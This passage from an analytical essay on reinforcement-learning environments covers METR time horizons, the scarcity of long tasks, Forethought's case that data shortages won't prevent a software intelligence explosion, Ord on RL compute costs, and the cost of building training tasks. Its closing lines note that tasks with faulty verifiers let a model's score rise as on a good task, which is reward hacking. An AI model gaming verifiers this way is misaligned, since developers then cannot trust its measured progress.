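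Greenblatt guessed that a new class of good environments takes engineers a few days to build, so to build one, a model might need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which seemed about three years away. The 27-hour horizon is for a 50% success rate. In early 2025, the 80% horizon was about a quarter as long as the 50% one. If that still holds, the 80% horizon is now about seven hours, and at the current rate it would reach 24 hours around mid-2027, again about a year earlier than expected.

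METR has also tried something close to a direct test by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which, like RL environments, need tasks and a way to score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. The summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful to METR.

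Greenblatt's claim is therefore only partly out of date. Models can now build large numbers of simple environments, such as the booking systems described earlier, and training in them helps small models. But models still seem to have trouble designing tasks that an expert would want to use.

### Are long tasks the scarce kind?

A critic of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, argued that developers will run short of examples of long projects. People publish finished programs and research papers, but seldom the months of drafts, failed experiments and feedback behind them. A model trained on the finished papers might learn what a good experiment looks like without learning how to use its results to choose the next one. Short examples may not make up for this, just as a model trained only on three-word phrases wouldn't learn to write a coherent page. Today's models can't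 easily write the missing examples either, because they can't yet do long projects. The critic thought this could delay general AI by a few years to several decades.

The same problem affects RL tasks. If an expert earns $100 an hour, checking a two-hour task by having one expert solve it costs $200, and checking a task that takes a working month costs $16,000. A large developer could easily afford a thousand month-long checks, at $16 million, but it would have to wait at least a month to learn that a task was flawed, and perhaps another month to test the corrected version.

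Long tasks are scarce even for the people who test AI. After METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, up from 14 before the expansion.

But the horizon has kept rising. If models could learn long work only from equally long tasks, a shortage of such tasks should have slowed the rise by now, unless developers have a large private supply. Practice on shorter tasks may be enough to explain the rise, because small gains in reliability add up over a long job, as in the earlier example of a job with 100 steps. If a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of work, a model with a one-hour horizon fails in half of all hours, and one with a 27-hour horizon fails in only about 2.5%. A model could in principle achieve that improvement by training only on one-hour tasks. The calculation doesn't cover projects where the hard part is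 choosing a good plan and the flaws in a bad one take weeks to appear.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the times recorded for people could move the horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, equal multiples of task length may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, on an earlier set of METR's tasks, going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the rapid early rise may have come from crossing that easier range.

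Models do much worse on ordinary work than on tests. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's.

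A shortage of long tasks wouldn't explain that gap, because the tasks at OpenAI took only an afternoon. They were probably vaguer than METR's and harder to check. A week-long project with an exact test may be easier to supply than an afternoon's work that only an experienced researcher can judge. Length could still become the main problem for projects that take months, which are longer than METR's tasks.

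### Could a lack of data stop AI from improving itself?

If AI takes over AI research, it may produce better AI, which does still better research. In a *software intelligence explosion*, this feedback makes algorithms improve faster and faster while the supply of chips hardly grows. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow such an explosion but not prevent it. "Data" here includes RL environments as well as text and recordings of experts at work.

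The first premise is that the process doesn't need ever more data. Better algorithms produce the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse data across experiments. Forethought acknowledges that some algorithms improve results only in larger training runs. It counts this problem as a shortage of computation, but says the problem "could very plausibly block" the explosion.

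The second premise concerns the quality of data. Developers now improve their data mostly by drawing on human knowledge, for example by paying bankers to build financial models or turning existing software into tasks. Once AI is better than the best people, it has to create better examples from scratch. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. RL can already train a model to perform better than the human examples it learned from.

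The third is that little has been written about new methods. Today's models learned about the transformer from the millions of explanations and programs people have written. If AI invents a replacement, there will be only a few papers about it, and current models learn poorly from so few. AI can write its own tutorials and practice tasks, but this takes time and computation. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

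Forethought's conclusion depends on these handicaps staying about the same from one step to the next. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress is slower but still accelerates. If the handicap doubled at each step, so that the improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought argues that the handicap should stay roughly constant because every new method starts without a literature and every improvement beyond human level lacks human examples. This is plausible, but nobody has measured whether the handicap stays constant. Tasks too advanced for people to check might also become harder to verify with each step. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the process take more than twice as long.

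The fourth premise is that good learning methods transfer widely, even though trained models often don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself both, works for either game. The transformer was designed for text but also handles images and sound. AI could therefore use digital tasks to develop a method that learns from little data, test it on other digital tasks and a few physical ones, and then use it to learn most jobs.

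After that, Forethought expects the remaining data to arrive quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each one. Companies might refuse to share what gives them an advantage, but an AI developer could offer to train a private version of its AI for each company. Forethought guesses that AI could then learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

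The sceptics interviewed by Transformer mostly dispute the beginning and end of this story. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research group GovAI, thinks the shortage of data will slow the automation of AI research. That work includes managing huge computing clusters, coordinating many projects and judging which ideas are promising, and much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects several such delays to add up to years.

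Forethought largely concedes this point, saying that if RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to build environments for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay automation. Its main argument applies only once AI matches human researchers, so it doesn't show that today's shortage of tasks is harmless.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts the later premise about learning from little data, and expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field. Other sceptics describe a trap in which models can't create realistic practice data because they don't understand messy situations, and can't learn to understand them without the data. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because safety limited how fast each version could learn. This is good evidence about learning methods that need a lot of data, but weaker evidence about a method that needs as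 little as a person does. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out that people learn to drive in about 20 hours, so such a method is possible. The disagreement is about how long AI would take to find it.

### Whether computation runs out first

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL itself was about to become too expensive to scale up. If so, developers might be unable to afford training on many more tasks even if they had them.

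Ord compared using more computation for RL with using it to let the finished model think longer about each problem. In charts published by OpenAI, 100 times as much thinking raised scores on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL, so each tenfold increase in RL raises scores only about as much as a threefold increase in thinking time.

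Ord then estimated how much more RL it would take to match the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times as much computation in pretraining. Other researchers had found that this increase is equivalent to roughly 1,000 times as much thinking, so matching it would take about a million times as much RL.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because developers did so little of it that the increase barely raised total computation. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the computation used for pretraining. But once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought that other leading developers were probably not far behind.

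The evidence for these rates is thin, coming mainly from a few charts by one company, OpenAI, some of which had the amounts of computation removed. It also reflects the tasks and methods OpenAI used at the time, and models might learn more from better tasks with the same computation. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of spending. METR's figures from November show no slowdown yet. Ord could still be right, because pretraining, better algorithms and longer thinking could all have kept the trend going while RL contributed less.

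Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation increases fourfold each year, which would allow a tenfold increase in about 20 months. But if Ord is right, ten times as much RL produces only a modest improvement, so developers have good reason to spend more on tasks that improve the model more per attempt.

### Making a task and training on it

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, make this case for expensive tasks. They run Mechanize, a company that sells environments, so they would profit if developers agreed. Their estimate of the cost of training on one task goes as follows:

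1. A model writes 500,000 tokens in each attempt.
2. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, an attempt costs $7.50.
3. With 64 attempts, a training run costs $480 per task.
4. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues reason that it makes little sense to save money on a task and then spend $2,400 training on it. In August 2025, they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices that Barber and Denain found are somewhat lower. Greenblatt's estimate of the training cost is also lower, at $10 to $1,000 per task. One reason could be that Erdil and colleagues use the price charged to customers, which includes a profit. They use that price because a developer could have sold the same computation instead.

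Developers probably reuse tasks, because they run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs use less than half of R&D compute. But each reuse adds another $480 in training costs, so by the fifth run, the total cost of training on a $2,000 task exceeds the cost of making it.

Whether the expensive task is the better purchase also depends on how many cheap tasks turn out to be bad. The table gives the total cost of building and training per useful task. It assumes that 40% of $200 tasks and 90% of $2,000 tasks are useful, which are shares invented for illustration.

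| Number of runs | $200 tasks, all kept | $2,000 tasks, all kept | $200 tasks, bad ones dropped after one run | $2,000 tasks, bad ones dropped after one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,700 | $2,760 | $1,700 | $2,760 |
| 5 | $6,500 | $4,890 | $3,620 | $4,680 |
| 25 | $30,500 | $15,560 | $13,220 | $14,280 |

If the developer keeps every task, the expensive ones are the better purchase if it uses them for at least three runs. If training costs a tenth as much, at $48 per run, that threshold rises to 26 runs. If the developer can recognise bad tasks after one run and drop them, the cheap ones remain the better purchase no matter how many times it reuses the rest.

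The same calculation favours generated tasks even more, because they cost almost nothing to make. If bad tasks were dropped after one run, generated tasks would be better value than the $2,000 tasks as long as more than about 17% of the generated ones were useful.

Tasks with faulty verifiers are harder to recognise and drop than impossible ones, because the model's score rises as it would on a good task. The table also leaves out the harm that training on these faulty tasks can do.
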